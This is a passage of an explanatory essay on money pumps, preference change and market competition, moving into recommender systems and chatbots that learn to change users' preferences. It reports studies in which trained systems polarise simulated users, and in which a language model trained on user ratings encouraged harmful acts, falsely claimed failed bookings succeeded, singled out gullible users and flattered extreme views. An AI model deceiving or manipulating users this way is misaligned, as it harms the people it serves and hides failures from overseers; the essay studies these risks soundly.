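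In the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference was only 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and grown to like the cold ones. But participants also grew more attached. Their sadness at the end of conversations rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and faster with the warmer ones. People who had used warm versions were also about 6 points more interested in seeking AI companionship in future. They showed no measurable improvement in emotional or social health compared with people who had used cold versions.

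On average, then, wanting and liking diverged. Over time, 23% of participants wanted the AI more but liked it less. Some people would show this pattern by chance, so the comparison between randomly assigned versions of the AI is more informative. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more person showed the pattern. If they also discussed emotional topics instead of politics, it was one more for every 11.

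This resembles the coffee habit that makes going without worse, since people came to want the product more without enjoying it correspondingly more. But the evidence that desire grew is weaker than the evidence that the appeal faded. Much of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access. The conversations were also free, so the trial can't show how much a company could have charged.

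It also gives no sign that a company could keep selling people switches between the two kinds of AI. That would require people to tire of whichever kind they had. Participants did tire of the warm versions, but those with cold versions grew to like them more, so someone who switched from warm to cold would probably have little reason to pay to switch back.

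## When competition between traders protects the agent

In the examples so far, the agent has dealt with only one trader. The agent that sold its bicycle for $11 pays $15 to get it back because nobody else will sell it for less. Economists have studied what happens when several traders compete for customers whose preferences change. They find that competition stops many money pumps but allows other losses, and that it protects people less well when the traders themselves change what customers want.

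### Naif and the monopolist

Laibson (2018), in *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, describes a consumer called Naif who lives for three days. If c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the amounts he consumes on each day, his utility functions on the three days are

U₁ = ln c₁ + ½(ln c₂ + ln c₃)

U₂ = ln c₂ + ½ ln c₃

U₃ = ln c₃

Here ln is the natural logarithm, so each extra unit on a given day adds less utility than the one before. Naif always gives the present day full weight and every later day half weight. On day one he cares equally about days two and three, but on day two he cares twice as much about day two as about day three. Nobody causes this change, and he doesn't expect it.

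He starts with (3, 2, 1), meaning three units for day one, two for day two and one for day three. His choices are easier to check by multiplying than by adding logarithms. On day one, he prefers whichever option has the larger c₁ · √(c₂c₃), and on day two, whichever has the larger c₂ · √c₃.

On day one, a monopolist offers him (2.91, 1.46, 1.46). What he has scores 3 × √2 = 4.24, and before rounding the offer scores the same, so he is willing to accept. He consumes his 2.91 units. On day two, the monopolist offers him 1.84 units for that day and 0.92 for the next in place of the 1.46 he holds for each. Both options now score 1.76, so he accepts again. (He is exactly indifferent each time, but the monopolist could add a crumb to make him prefer the trade.)

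| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| After the first trade | 2.91 | 1.46 | 1.46 | 5.83 |
| After the second trade | 2.91 | 1.84 | 0.92 | 5.67 |

Naif ends up with less on every day, and the monopolist keeps about a third of a unit. This works like the pump with goods A and B, except that good A is now a two-to-one split between days two and three, and good B is an even split.

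A sophisticated consumer with the same utility functions avoids the pump. She knows that on day two she will trade until she has twice as much for that day as for the next, so she foresees that accepting the first offer would leave her with (2.91, 1.84, 0.92). She refuses the offer because that bundle's utility to her on day one is only 3.78.

The monopolist can't profit from her with a different offer either. Suppose an offer would leave her with c₁ on day one, 2x on day two and x on day three. She accepts only if c₁ · √(2x · x) is at least 3√2, which means that c₁ · x must be at least 3. The monopolist has to supply c₁ + 3x units. For any offer she would accept, this total is at least 6, and it equals 6 only at (3, 2, 1), which she already has.

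### What competition changes

Now suppose many traders can supply a unit of consumption for any day at the same cost. If one of them charges Naif a fee, another will offer the same swap for less, until units for different days trade one for one. On day one, Naif swaps half a unit of day two's consumption for half a unit of day three's, which gives him (3, 1.5, 1.5). On day two, he changes his mind and swaps the half unit back. He ends with (3, 2, 1), which is what he started with.

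Laibson and Yariv prove a general theorem of this kind in *Safety in Markets* (2007). In competitive equilibrium, no consumer takes part in a series of trades that strictly reduces what they started with. Consumers may have any beliefs about their own future choices, so the theorem covers both Naif and the sophisticated consumer. The theorem requires their preferences to be time-separable, meaning that utility is a sum of one term for each period. Consumers must also know the prices of later consumption, and those prices must not change from one period to the next.

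Intuitively, the proof works because at fixed prices, every trade exchanges things of equal market value. A bundle with less of something and no more of anything else has a lower market value than the original, so a consumer could end up with it only by throwing value away. With time-separable preferences, she has no reason to do that, because she could use the spare value to consume more today, which she would enjoy and which wouldn't affect how she later divides whatever she has left.

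Laibson and Yariv give an example in which this argument fails because preferences aren't time-separable. As Selden and Wei restate it, the consumer's utilities on days one and two are

U₁ = c₃

U₂ = ln(c₁ + αc₂ + c₃) + c₂

where α is between 0 and 1. Take α = ½ and let every unit cost 1. If she reaches day two with 0.8 to spend, having consumed nothing on day one, she spends 0.6 on that day and leaves 0.2 for day three. If she has only 0.5, she saves all of it. On day one she cares only about day three, so she would rather throw away 0.3 than keep it. Consuming the 0.3 on day one would be worse still, because she would then save nothing on day two.

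The theorem also requires trading to be free. In an earlier version of *Safety in Markets*, Yariv and Laibson (2004) find that with transaction costs, Dutch books are plausible only for people with inaccurate beliefs about their own future behaviour. If each swap used up 0.05 units, Naif would lose 0.1 units by trading back and forth, even though no trader made a profit. The sophisticated consumer wouldn't make the first swap.

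The theorem implies that a market could be full of people like Naif and still contain no Dutch books. This undermines the argument, sometimes made by economists, that preferences like Naif's must be rare because people rarely impoverish themselves through trade.

### Effective consistency

Selden and Wei offer an alternative to time-separability, which they call effective consistency. It requires the naive and sophisticated plans to agree at all prices and incomes, and one unchanging utility function to explain them. They show that if every consumer's utilities take one of two forms, and prices behave as expected, there is a competitive equilibrium without a Dutch book. One of these forms is

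U₁ = f₁(g(c₁) · c₂, g(c₁) · c₃)

U₂ = f₂(g(c₁) · c₂, g(c₁) · c₃)

With these utilities, the amount a consumer spends on day one doesn't depend on later prices or on how her tastes will change. A change of taste affects only how she divides the rest. Her tastes on day two can depend on what she consumed on day one, so this condition includes some habits that Laibson and Yariv's theorem doesn't cover. In the other form, consumption on the last day adds utility at a constant rate, and only the value of day two's consumption changes.

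Naif is effectively consistent too, because his utilities are logarithmic. In a competitive market he buys what he would buy if he had always had the utility function

Û = ln c₁ + ⅔ ln c₂ + ⅓ ln c₃

With six units to spend at equal prices, this is highest at (3, 2, 1). But Naif accepts the monopolist's first offer, while someone who really had this utility function would refuse it because it lowers Û from 1.56 to 1.45. Effective consistency therefore predicts what he buys at market prices, but not how he responds to a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Selden and Wei acknowledge that such a consumer is still vulnerable to a carefully chosen series of trades.

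### Worse off on every day

Competition can still leave every time-slice of a consumer worse off. Laibson shows this by changing the starting amounts to (5/2, 2, 3/2), which also add up to six. On day one Naif trades for (3, 1.5, 1.5), because it scores 4.5 and his starting amounts score 4.33. On day two he trades again and ends with (3, 2, 1).

By his day-one preferences, this outcome scores 4.24, so he would have done better not to trade. On day two he has the same amount for that day as he started with, but less for day three, when he consumes one unit instead of one and a half. Yet this isn't a Dutch book, because he consumed an extra half unit on day one and the market value of his consumption never fell.

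The sophisticated consumer also ends up with (3, 2, 1). She would like to keep her original amounts, but she knows that on day two she would trade the remaining 3.5 units for about 2.33 that day and 1.17 the next. That outcome would score only 4.12 by her day-one preferences, so she consumes more on day one. Both consumers would be better off if the market closed after day one.

She could also commit herself on day one by buying a contract that fixes her later consumption. Laibson warns that the contract wouldn't work if a third party could help her get out of it. On day two she would gladly accept that help, so the competing traders who protect her from a monopolist can also undo her commitment.

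### When a trader causes the change

Laibson and Yariv's theorem doesn't require preferences to change by themselves, so competition can also protect people from some induced preference shifts. In the pump with goods A and B, if rivals offered to swap B back for A at cost, the agent would trade with them and the exploiter couldn't collect its second fee. The exploiter would then have no reason to pay for the persuasion.

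An exploiter can avoid competition by making the agent want something that only the exploiter sells. Laibson imagines someone who believes that eating an apple will save their life and so values one at $10 million. In a competitive market they still pay the ordinary price. But if they believe that only apples from one farm will save them, the farmer can charge them a fortune. Similarly, a cyclist who has come to prefer comfort can buy a comfortable bicycle from any shop, but if the exploiter has persuaded her that she misses her old bicycle, only the exploiter can sell it to her.

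Rivals may also be absent at the moment the preference changes. A salesman in a customer's living room can persuade her and take her order before she speaks to anyone else. An app can do the same by showing an offer right after the content that made the user want it. Lower prices from other traders the next morning don't help an agent whose new preference would have faded by then.

Perrier's theoretical preprint *Post-AGI Economies* (2026) examines a similar gap in time. Under the second welfare theorem, a government can, given certain conditions, reach any efficient distribution of goods by redistributing wealth and then letting people trade. Perrier asks what other conditions must hold in an economy with highly capable AI systems, which might be able to predict and manipulate what people want.

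Perrier defines a manipulation externality as an effect of one agent's action on how another agent forms preferences. It matters for the theorem if it changes which affordable options the second agent prefers to the planned one and nobody has anticipated the change, priced it, compensated for it or governed it through rights. Changes that come from someone's own legitimate learning or from public information don't count.

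Lemma 1 of the preprint concerns manipulation after the government transfers the money but before people trade. The person then chooses using different preferences from those the prices were worked out from. For example, the government might give a man enough money to buy a fast bicycle, and someone might persuade him to want a comfortable one before he reaches the shop. If he can afford the comfortable one, he will buy it, and the planned distribution will fail.

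The lemma follows almost directly from the definitions, and Perrier offers no data on how common such manipulation is. The lemma also doesn't show that the man has lost anything, since he may have paid a fair price for a bicycle he will enjoy. Timing matters for money pumps too, because prices that depend on what people wanted before someone influenced them may be wrong by the time those people trade.

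An exploiter who influences many people at once can also move prices, which breaks an assumption of Laibson and Yariv's theorem. Selden and Wei give an example of an economy of naive consumers in which prices on day two differ from those implied on day one, because everyone's tastes have changed. Suppose Naif started with 2 units for day two and 1 for day three, and has traded to get 1.5 for each. Overnight, an advertising campaign makes everyone keener to consume on day two, and a unit for that day now costs two units for day three. If Naif wants to return to 2 units for day two, he must give up 1 unit for day three. He ends with 2 and 0.5, half a unit less than he started with, although every trader charged him the market price. The gain goes to whoever held units for day two when the price rose, and the people who ran the campaign could have bought some beforehand.

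Traders may also compete to change the customer's preferences. Suppose one shop is the only seller of bicycle A and another is the only seller of bicycle B, and each takes the other's bicycle in part exchange. Starting with the seller of B, each shop in turn advertises to a customer who owns A until she prefers its bicycle, then charges her $3 to swap. After two swaps, she has A again and $6 less, just as if one exploiter had arranged both trades, though neither shop needed to plan a pump. But if both shops advertise at the same time, their efforts may cancel out, and she may keep her bicycle.

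### Firms that profit from naive customers

Firms may be able to charge more when customers misjudge their offers, even if many firms compete. Laibson reports that he, Gabaix and colleagues found that when customers' errors follow a bell curve, going from 10 competing firms to 1,000 reduces the markup (the gap between price and cost) by only about half.

Competition can also push firms to use hidden charges. In Gabaix and Laibson's 2006 model, banks compete on the price of an account, but naive customers don't foresee the fees they will later run up. Suppose an account costs a bank $100 to provide, half of its customers are naive, and each naive customer pays $90 in fees. Competition pushes the opening price down to $55, where the bank breaks even. Naive customers pay $145 in total. Sophisticated customers avoid the fees with, say, $10 worth of effort, so the account costs them only $65.

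An honest bank would have to charge everyone $100. It could advertise the other bank's fees, but a customer who learned about them would be better off staying with that bank and avoiding the fees. Neither bank therefore gains by educating her, which Laibson calls the "curse of education".

Heidhues and Koszegi (2010), in *Exploiting Naivete about Self-Control in the Credit Market*, find something similar for loans. Lenders compete for borrowers who, like Naif, have a taste for immediate gratification. Most types of borrower who aren't fully sophisticated get a contract that has cheap basic terms but requires early repayment and imposes large penalties for delay. They borrow too much, put off repaying, pay the penalties and end up much worse off. Competition doesn't protect them because they choose a lender while they still expect to repay on time, so they give little weight to the penalties.

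This doesn't contradict Laibson and Yariv's theorem. The borrower gets money to spend early in return for paying more later, so her loss isn't a Dutch book. She also can't reverse her decision at market prices when she changes her mind, because her contract already sets the price of delay.

Rubinstein and Spiegler (2008), in *Money Pumps in the Market*, study people who look at one previous buyer of a lottery and buy it too if that person had a good experience. They show that a market can exploit such people over time through speculative trade in an asset with no intrinsic value. These buyers are wrong about what they are buying, whereas Laibson and Yariv's theorem allows people to be wrong only about their own future choices.

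In all three models, firms take advantage of mistakes that customers already make. A lender that could also make delay more likely, perhaps by never sending reminders, would collect more in penalties and could afford to advertise cheaper loans. Naive borrowers would then choose this lender over those that sent reminders, and the other lenders might have to stop sending them to keep customers.

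## Why a learning system can gain by changing its users' preferences

A lender who stops sending reminders presumably knows what they were for, but a recommender system, software that chooses what each person sees on a website or app, can learn a similar practice without anyone at the company having thought of it. Its designers only have to give it the goal of getting as many clicks as possible over many rounds and let it learn by trial and error.

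Suppose a video app shows a user one clip per round. She likes cookery and clicks on half of the cookery clips she sees. She clicks on only 30% of clips about celebrity quarrels, but after five of them she acquires a taste for them and clicks on 90% from then on. Over T rounds, cookery earns the app 0.5T clicks on average. If T is at least five, quarrels earn

5 × 0.3 + (T − 5) × 0.9 = 0.9T − 3

| Rounds | Clicks from cookery | Clicks from quarrels |
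|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 7 | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| 8 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| 30 | 15.0 | 24.0 |

By changing her taste, the app loses one click over the first five rounds but gains 0.4 clicks in every later round, so it has a net gain from the eighth round on.

Engineers call this kind of trial and error reinforcement learning. In one common form, Q-learning, the system estimates how many clicks will eventually follow from each thing it could show in each situation. At first it chooses partly at random. If it chose between cookery and quarrel clips with equal probability, one user in 32 would get five quarrel clips in a row. Those users then click 90% of the time, which raises the estimate for showing a fifth quarrel clip after four others. That raises the estimate for the fourth clip, and so on back to the first. This process requires only a record of what the system showed and what people clicked,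 with no concept of taste. The engineers who set clicks as the goal may notice only that clicks increased.

### Looking one round ahead

A myopic recommender counts only the clicks in the current round. It compares 0.5 with 0.3 and shows cookery every time, so it never has a reason to change the user's taste. Many systems fall somewhere in between and count a click n rounds ahead as γⁿ clicks today, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. If the app runs indefinitely, changing her taste pays when

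0.3 + 0.6γ⁵ > 0.5

which means γ must be above about 0.80.

*Impatient Bandits* (2025) reports that companies still commonly predict how likely a user is to engage briefly with each item, then show the likeliest one. It also describes a method by Maystre and colleagues that adds a forecast of how strong a listening habit the user will form with each item. The method assumes that recommendations satisfy people in the long run partly by fostering such habits. A system like this takes into account the future effects of today's recommendation, though the listener may well be glad of the habit.

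Making a system myopic is also harder than it sounds. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, say that an incentive is present if some behaviour would improve a system's score, and hidden if the system nevertheless learns as though the incentive weren't there. They tested whether a change of training method could reveal a hidden incentive, using a Prisoner's Dilemma that a learner plays against its own previous move:

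| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always gains half a point now and loses a whole point in the next round. A learner that maximizes only the current round's reward should therefore always defect, although it would earn more reward over time by cooperating. Cooperating is like showing a quarrel clip, since both give up reward now for more reward later.

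Simple myopic learners did defect. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Learners that happened to cooperate tended to score higher, so the procedure copied them. Large populations often ended up cooperating, although each learner still adjusted only to the current round.

The same could happen at the video app. Suppose the company runs twenty myopic recommenders, each with its own users, and copies the most successful ones every ten rounds. After ten rounds, a recommender that happened to start with a bias towards quarrels would have 6 clicks per user and one that showed cookery would have 5, so the company would copy the first. An ordinary product test, in which a company compares two versions of an app for a month and keeps the one with more clicks, can have the same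 effect.

Krueger and colleagues also found that Q-learning could go wrong without any copying. With γ set to zero, three of five runs settled on cooperating 80–90% of the time. They attribute this to the learner usually repeating its last move. Cooperation therefore usually follows cooperation and scores 0, while defection usually follows defection and scores −½, so the learner credits the current move with the effect of the previous one.

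Krueger and colleagues then built a toy news recommender in which showing an article always increases the reader's interest in its topic, so readers' interests would have drifted under any training method. Population-based training made them drift faster and further, and it also changed the mix of readers more quickly. A recommender can make its audience easier to predict by driving some people away, which improves its score without changing anyone's preferences. The researchers tried moving the learners between copies of the environment so that none could benefit from its own earlier actions. This mostly worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

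### When the reward depends on the user's taste

An engineer can check for this kind of incentive before training anything. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, do so with causal diagrams, in which an arrow means that one thing can affect another. For a recommender, the diagram contains two routes from the posts to the clicks:

posts → user's opinion → clicks

posts → clicks

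A system has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if influencing that variable is a means to more reward. This is the case when, under every best policy, the expected reward would be different if the system showed the same things but the variable had the value that a different decision would have given it. In the video app, with enough rounds, the best policy is to show quarrels until the user clicks on 90% of them. If she saw the same clips but still had the taste that cookery gave her, she would click on 30%, so the app has a control incentive on her taste.

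Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when it contains a path from the system's decision, through the variable, to the reward. Both halves of the path are necessary. If some clips made the user sleepy but her sleepiness didn't affect her clicks, it would be a side effect that the system had no incentive to cause. The system also has no incentive to influence the opinions she held before she joined, because no clip can change them now, even though they affect her clicks.

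The diagram can't show how strong the incentive is. It includes the path through the user's taste even for a seven-round app, where changing her taste would lose clicks. A control incentive also doesn't imply an intention. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes intention, which concerns the reasons for which an agent chose its policy, from a control incentive, which concerns whether the best policies would gain or lose by influencing a variable. So an engineer can say that a recommender has an incentive to change people's tastes without claiming that it intends to.

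### Simulated users

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, tested whether a learning system would act on such an incentive. Their recommender showed a simulated user 30 political posts, choosing each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. It received one point per click, and its only inputs were the number of posts it had shown from each source and the number the user had clicked.

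Of the five users, the most left-wing began by clicking on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of the others, and the most right-wing did the reverse. The researchers also assumed that posts from the opposing side make people more partisan, so each right-wing post shown to a left-wing user raised, on average, that user's chance of clicking on later left-wing posts, up to a limit of 75%.

After training, the recommender treated left-wing users in three stages. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it showed them centrist and left-wing posts, which revealed what kind of users they were. In the second quarter, it showed them mostly right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked. In the second half, it showed them mostly left-wing posts, which they now clicked more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and it followed the same pattern with new users who were not in its training. Nothing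 in the simulation could polarise the centrist user, and the recommender showed that user centrist posts.

Kasirzadeh and Evans call this user tampering. They say a recommender exploits user tampering if, in some situation, it chooses differently than it would have after the same training in a world where recommendations don't affect preferences. This definition is useful because it excludes systems that merely adapt to their users.

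The researchers built the polarising effect into the simulation, so the result doesn't show whether real people react this way. The recommender learned by itself to use the effect, but it got a similar number of clicks to a crude policy that recommended at random for ten rounds and then stuck with the source that had done best. It is worrying that training kept leading to the manipulative policy even though it gained so little, but the small gain also means a company might lose little by ruling that policy out.

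*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared a myopic recommender with one that maximised long-term engagement. The simulated users all started with similar tastes and gradually adopted preferences that they expected the recommender to satisfy. Users with certain tastes chose less randomly, which let a recommender get more engagement from them. The long-term recommender drove nearly everyone towards one such set of tastes.

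The researchers then scored what the users had consumed in three ways:

| Preferences used for scoring | Myopic recommender | Long-term recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Those the users had at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 |
| Those they started with | 1.99 | −0.08 |
| Those they would have developed with random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 |

By their new preferences, users of the long-term recommender did better. By their original preferences, what they consumed was worth nothing. A company that measured only engagement would see the first row and prefer the long-term system. (Carroll and colleagues also trained recommenders with a penalty for changing preferences.)

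The myopic recommender moved people in the same direction, though less far, so a system can change preferences even without an incentive to do so. As with Kasirzadeh and Evans, the size of the effect depends on the set-up, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose theirs so that a long-term learner would manipulate its users. In *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) deliberately rewarded recommenders for shifting simulated users' political beliefs, whereas the manipulative recommenders in the two earlier simulations learned to manipulate users when rewarded only for engagement.

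### Users who notice

In these simulations, the users do nothing to protect themselves. Later theoretical work asks what happens if they do. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) places opinions on a scale from −1 (against) to 1 (in favour). A user starts at x₀, and the platform keeps showing articles with position u₀. If the user always clicks, their opinion settles at

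ηx₀ + (1 − η)u₀

where η is the weight that the original opinion keeps. With η at 0.6, someone who starts fully opposed and sees only favourable articles ends at −0.2, close to neutral. But if users click less and less over time, their opinion returns to where it began. They can also adjust how often they click so as to keep the drift within a limit of their choosing.

In *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025) extend the idea to users whose friends also influence them, and find conditions under which these users are better off ignoring some recommendations, even though they then consume less.

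This is sophisticated choice applied to a news feed, so it works only if users act on what they foresee, which the participants in Allcott and colleagues' phone experiment hardly did. If users did ignore some recommendations, though, the app would gain less by changing their preferences. Suppose the woman who likes cookery skips enough quarrel clips that it takes fifteen of them to change her taste. Even if she still clicks on 30% of them, the app now loses three clicks while changing her taste and comes out ahead only from the 23rd round on.

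It is also hard to tell from a platform's records whether a taste has changed. If someone rarely sees cookery clips, the system has little chance to learn that she likes them. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), which includes a field experiment, argues that a temporary change to a feed can have lasting effects because the system learns from how people respond to it. The new feed may just be closer to what they liked all along.

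### Language models that learn from ratings

Companies can also train chatbots on users' reactions, such as a thumbs up or thumbs down after each answer. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied how this training could affect Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already been through safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. The researchers retrained the model on the best and worst conversations, collected new ones, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped improving.

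They used four kinds of conversation:

- In therapy conversations, users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rated the model highly if it supported them. It learned to encourage them.
- When users asked for help with a booking, the booking tool always failed, and they gave poor ratings if the model told them so. It learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip.
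- Some users were undecided about a risky step, such as trying a cigarette. The simulation gave those who took it a good experience, which could raise their later ratings. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users took the step.
- In political conversations, the model learned to agree strongly with whatever view the user held, however extreme.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of retraining, but only some of it involved changing what people wanted. In the therapy and political conversations, the model flattered desires and opinions that users already had, and lying about a booking changes a belief rather than a preference. The undecided smokers are the clearest case of an induced preference shift, though Williams and colleagues call that part of their set-up unrealistic. Another case is talking someone out of a trip, as when the model asked, "are you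 sure you want to go to New York with this weather?" When the model could not provide a booking, it could get a better rating by persuading the user not to want one.

The researchers also made the therapy conversations more realistic by assuming that most users would rate harmful encouragement badly. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to identify them from background details, such as signs that they were gullible or depended heavily on the chatbot. It gave those users harmful encouragement and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

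Even a group as small as 2% of users could influence the training. Suppose encouragement raises the average rating by 0.4 among susceptible users and lowers it by 0.4 among the rest. Encouraging everyone would lower the model's overall average by 0.384, but encouraging only the susceptible 2% would raise it by 0.008. Training would not remove even this tiny improvement, because it doesn't lower ratings from anyone else. A company that checked a random sample of conversations would probably miss the problem.

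Williams and colleagues also let the trained models write private reasoning before answering. They found some signs of deliberate strategy, but more often the models produced distorted justifications for whatever the training had rewarded. This fits the view that a system can come to manipulate people without planning to. But the users were simulated and the conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, so the study can't show how real people's preferences would change over months of use.

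### Attention instead of money

Like the exploiter with goods A and B, the video app profits from a preference shift that it caused. The click that it gives up in the first five rounds corresponds to k, the cost of persuasion. But the user gives up time rather than money, and the company sells that time to advertisers. She never sees a price that she could refuse. She usually ends up with a new taste rather than her old one, so this is one-way extraction. Whether she lost depends on which of her preferences one uses to judge, as with the customer whose lamp an advertisement made more attractive, and the scores from Carroll and colleagues show how much the answers can differ.

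A recommender could gain by changing users' tastes back and forth if new tastes wore off. Suppose that a user clicks on 90% of clips of quarrels for ten rounds, then tires of them and clicks on 50%. By then she has lost her taste for cookery, but showing her five cookery clips, which she clicks on 30% of the time, would revive it for another ten rounds at 90%. Each switch takes fifteen rounds and earns 10.5 clicks on average, while showing her only one kind of clip would earn 7.5 over the same time once she had tired of it. A system that maximized clicks over a long enough period would keep switching her between the two, and she would return to her original taste every thirty rounds.

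Even this would be a money pump only if she would rather have had the time back. If she enjoyed the variety, she would be more like the woman who pays to change shirts at weekends. None of the simulations described here produced such a circle. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, for instance, users became more partisan on average and had no way to return to their earlier preferences.

### A learner that chooses its own goal

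The recommender in these examples always has the same goal, clicks, and the user's taste only affects how many it gets. Some designers instead let a system learn its goal from people while already acting on what it has learned. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) show in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* that such a system may knowingly choose actions that are worse by every goal it is considering.

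Armstrong and colleagues give the example of a child who doesn't know whether to become a banker or a doctor, and who will adopt whichever goal a parent names. The banker goal is easier to satisfy and gives a reward of 10, while the doctor goal gives 1. The child knows the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", so asks the mother. The child is choosing the answer rather than learning it. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process riggable.

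Now suppose that asking the mother costs 2 points, perhaps for a long journey, and asking the father is free.

| | Score by the banker goal | Score by the doctor goal | Goal the child adopts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks the mother | 8 | −1 | Banker |
| Asks the father | 10 | 1 | Doctor |

Asking the mother is 2 points worse by either goal. But the child scores each option by the goal it would lead to, so asking her gets 8 points, the alternative gets 1, and the child makes the journey. Anyone who controlled access to the mother could demand up to 9 points for it.

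This is closer to a money pump than anything the recommenders do, because the loss is the same by both standards, like the $6 lost in the pump with goods A and B. The child also knows everything in advance, but foresight doesn't help because the child, unlike a sophisticated agent, judges each outcome by the preferences that come with it.

The problem disappears if the answer depends only on facts that the child can't affect. If the parents are sure to agree, but the child doesn't know what they will say, then asking either of them reveals the answer, and the child has no reason to pay for the journey. Armstrong and colleagues call a process like this uninfluenceable.

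It isn't enough to use a weaker safeguard, which requires only that the learner's actions don't change the goal it should expect to end up with on average. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and its goal is to win with that colour. Before the toss, it can choose to swap the goals, so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. Whether or not it swaps, there is a 50% chance that its goal will be a win for white. The program will swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

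A recommender that aimed to give its user whatever she wanted, and learned what that was from her clicks, would be in the child's position. It could find out what she likes now, or it could show her quarrels for five rounds and change her preferences to ones that are easier to satisfy.

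## Which preferences a system should serve when it can change them

A recommender that learns its goal from its user could serve the preferences she had before it influenced her, the ones she has afterwards, or some mixture. After a completed money pump, this choice doesn't change the size of the loss. The agent with goods A and B lost $6 by its first valuation and $6 by its second, so it also lost $6 by any average of the two.

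One-way changes are harder to judge. The customer who bought the advertised lamp lost $5 by her old valuation and gained $1 by her new one. If the old valuation gets weight w and the new one gets 1 − w, her result in dollars is

−5w + (1 − w) = 1 − 6w

She therefore gained only if the old valuation should get less than a sixth of the weight, and we can't determine the right weight from her purchases.

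### Earlier preferences, later preferences or an average

Setting w to 1 means serving the preferences a person has at the time of the decision. A system that does this can't raise its score by changing the preferences it is scored against, but it may hold people to ambitions they come to regret. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) adapts an example from Parfit. Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. His AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he will dislike the life once he has it. An assistant that serves his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he is.

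Setting w to 0 serves the preferences a person ends up with. One reason to do this is that people often judge their choices better in hindsight, but a person who has been manipulated thoroughly enough will also approve of the result. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. An assistant that aims at her eventual satisfaction may do better by soothing her worries about her health than by encouraging good habits. Alice then ends up eating badly and feeling content, which might have horrified her at the start.

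The philosopher Pettigrew (2019), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, argues for an average. He treats a person as a group made up of past, present and future selves, and the present self as the member who currently makes decisions for the group. If uᵢ(o) is the utility of outcome o to self i, and p(o) is the probability the person now gives to o if they choose a certain option, that option is worth

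Σ p(o) · Σ wᵢ · uᵢ(o)

The first sum runs over outcomes and the second over selves, and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. In Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), a summary of the book, Pettigrew applies this to his own decision about whether to adopt a child. He might not want a child now but expect to value being a parent if he became one. The weight he gives his future self could then make it rational to adopt. He also thinks people may owe weight to past selves whose sacrifices benefit them.

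The main difficulty is choosing the weights. Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, discusses Pettigrew's example of Fernando, who can sign an irrevocable agreement to give 10% of his pension to charity. Fernando wants to sign now, but he knows that once retired he will prefer to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. His position is much like the young Russian nobleman's, except that he can bind his older self. Pettigrew thinks he should sign. Burri points out that the theory's requirements of rationality support neither signing nor refusing, because they allow any weights that add up to 1.

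Pettigrew suggests that it is reasonable to give more weight to selves that resemble the present one, which favours signing. But Burri imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and will prefer charity later. On Pettigrew's suggestion, she should keep the money for portraits, although one could reasonably think that her later values are better and deserve more weight.

Weighting by resemblance also gives limited protection against someone who changes a person slowly. Each new self resembles the one before it, so every small change could be acceptable when it is made, even if the first self would have given the last one hardly any weight.

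Averaging also requires a common scale for the utilities of different selves, and some ability to predict what the later selves will value. Pettigrew defends both assumptions, but he is writing for people who choose for their own selves. If the shop chose the weights for its customer, it would have a reason to make w less than a sixth.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Carroll and colleagues study the same problem for AI systems. The standard mathematical model in reinforcement learning, a Markov decision process, has a set of states, a set of actions, probabilities for how each action changes the state, and a reward function that scores each step. Carroll and colleagues add a variable θ for the person's cognitive state, which includes any preferences, beliefs or emotions that affect how they judge the system's actions. The system's action a can change both the outside state s and the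 cognitive state, with probability

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

Each cognitive state has its own reward function R_θ, which can score any step, including steps taken in a different state. Carroll and colleagues call a problem normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have.

In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a conspiracy theorist. If it doesn't, he stays as he was or returns to his original views. The original Bob gives a step without conspiracy theories 10 points and a step with them −100. The converted Bob gives a step without them −100 and a step with them 100. Over three steps, the system's two main options score as follows:

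| Preferences used for scoring | Never shows them | Always shows them |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's original preferences | 30 | −300 |
| The converted Bob's preferences | −300 | 300 |
| Those Bob has at each step | 30 | 100 |
| Those Bob ends up with | 30 | 300 |

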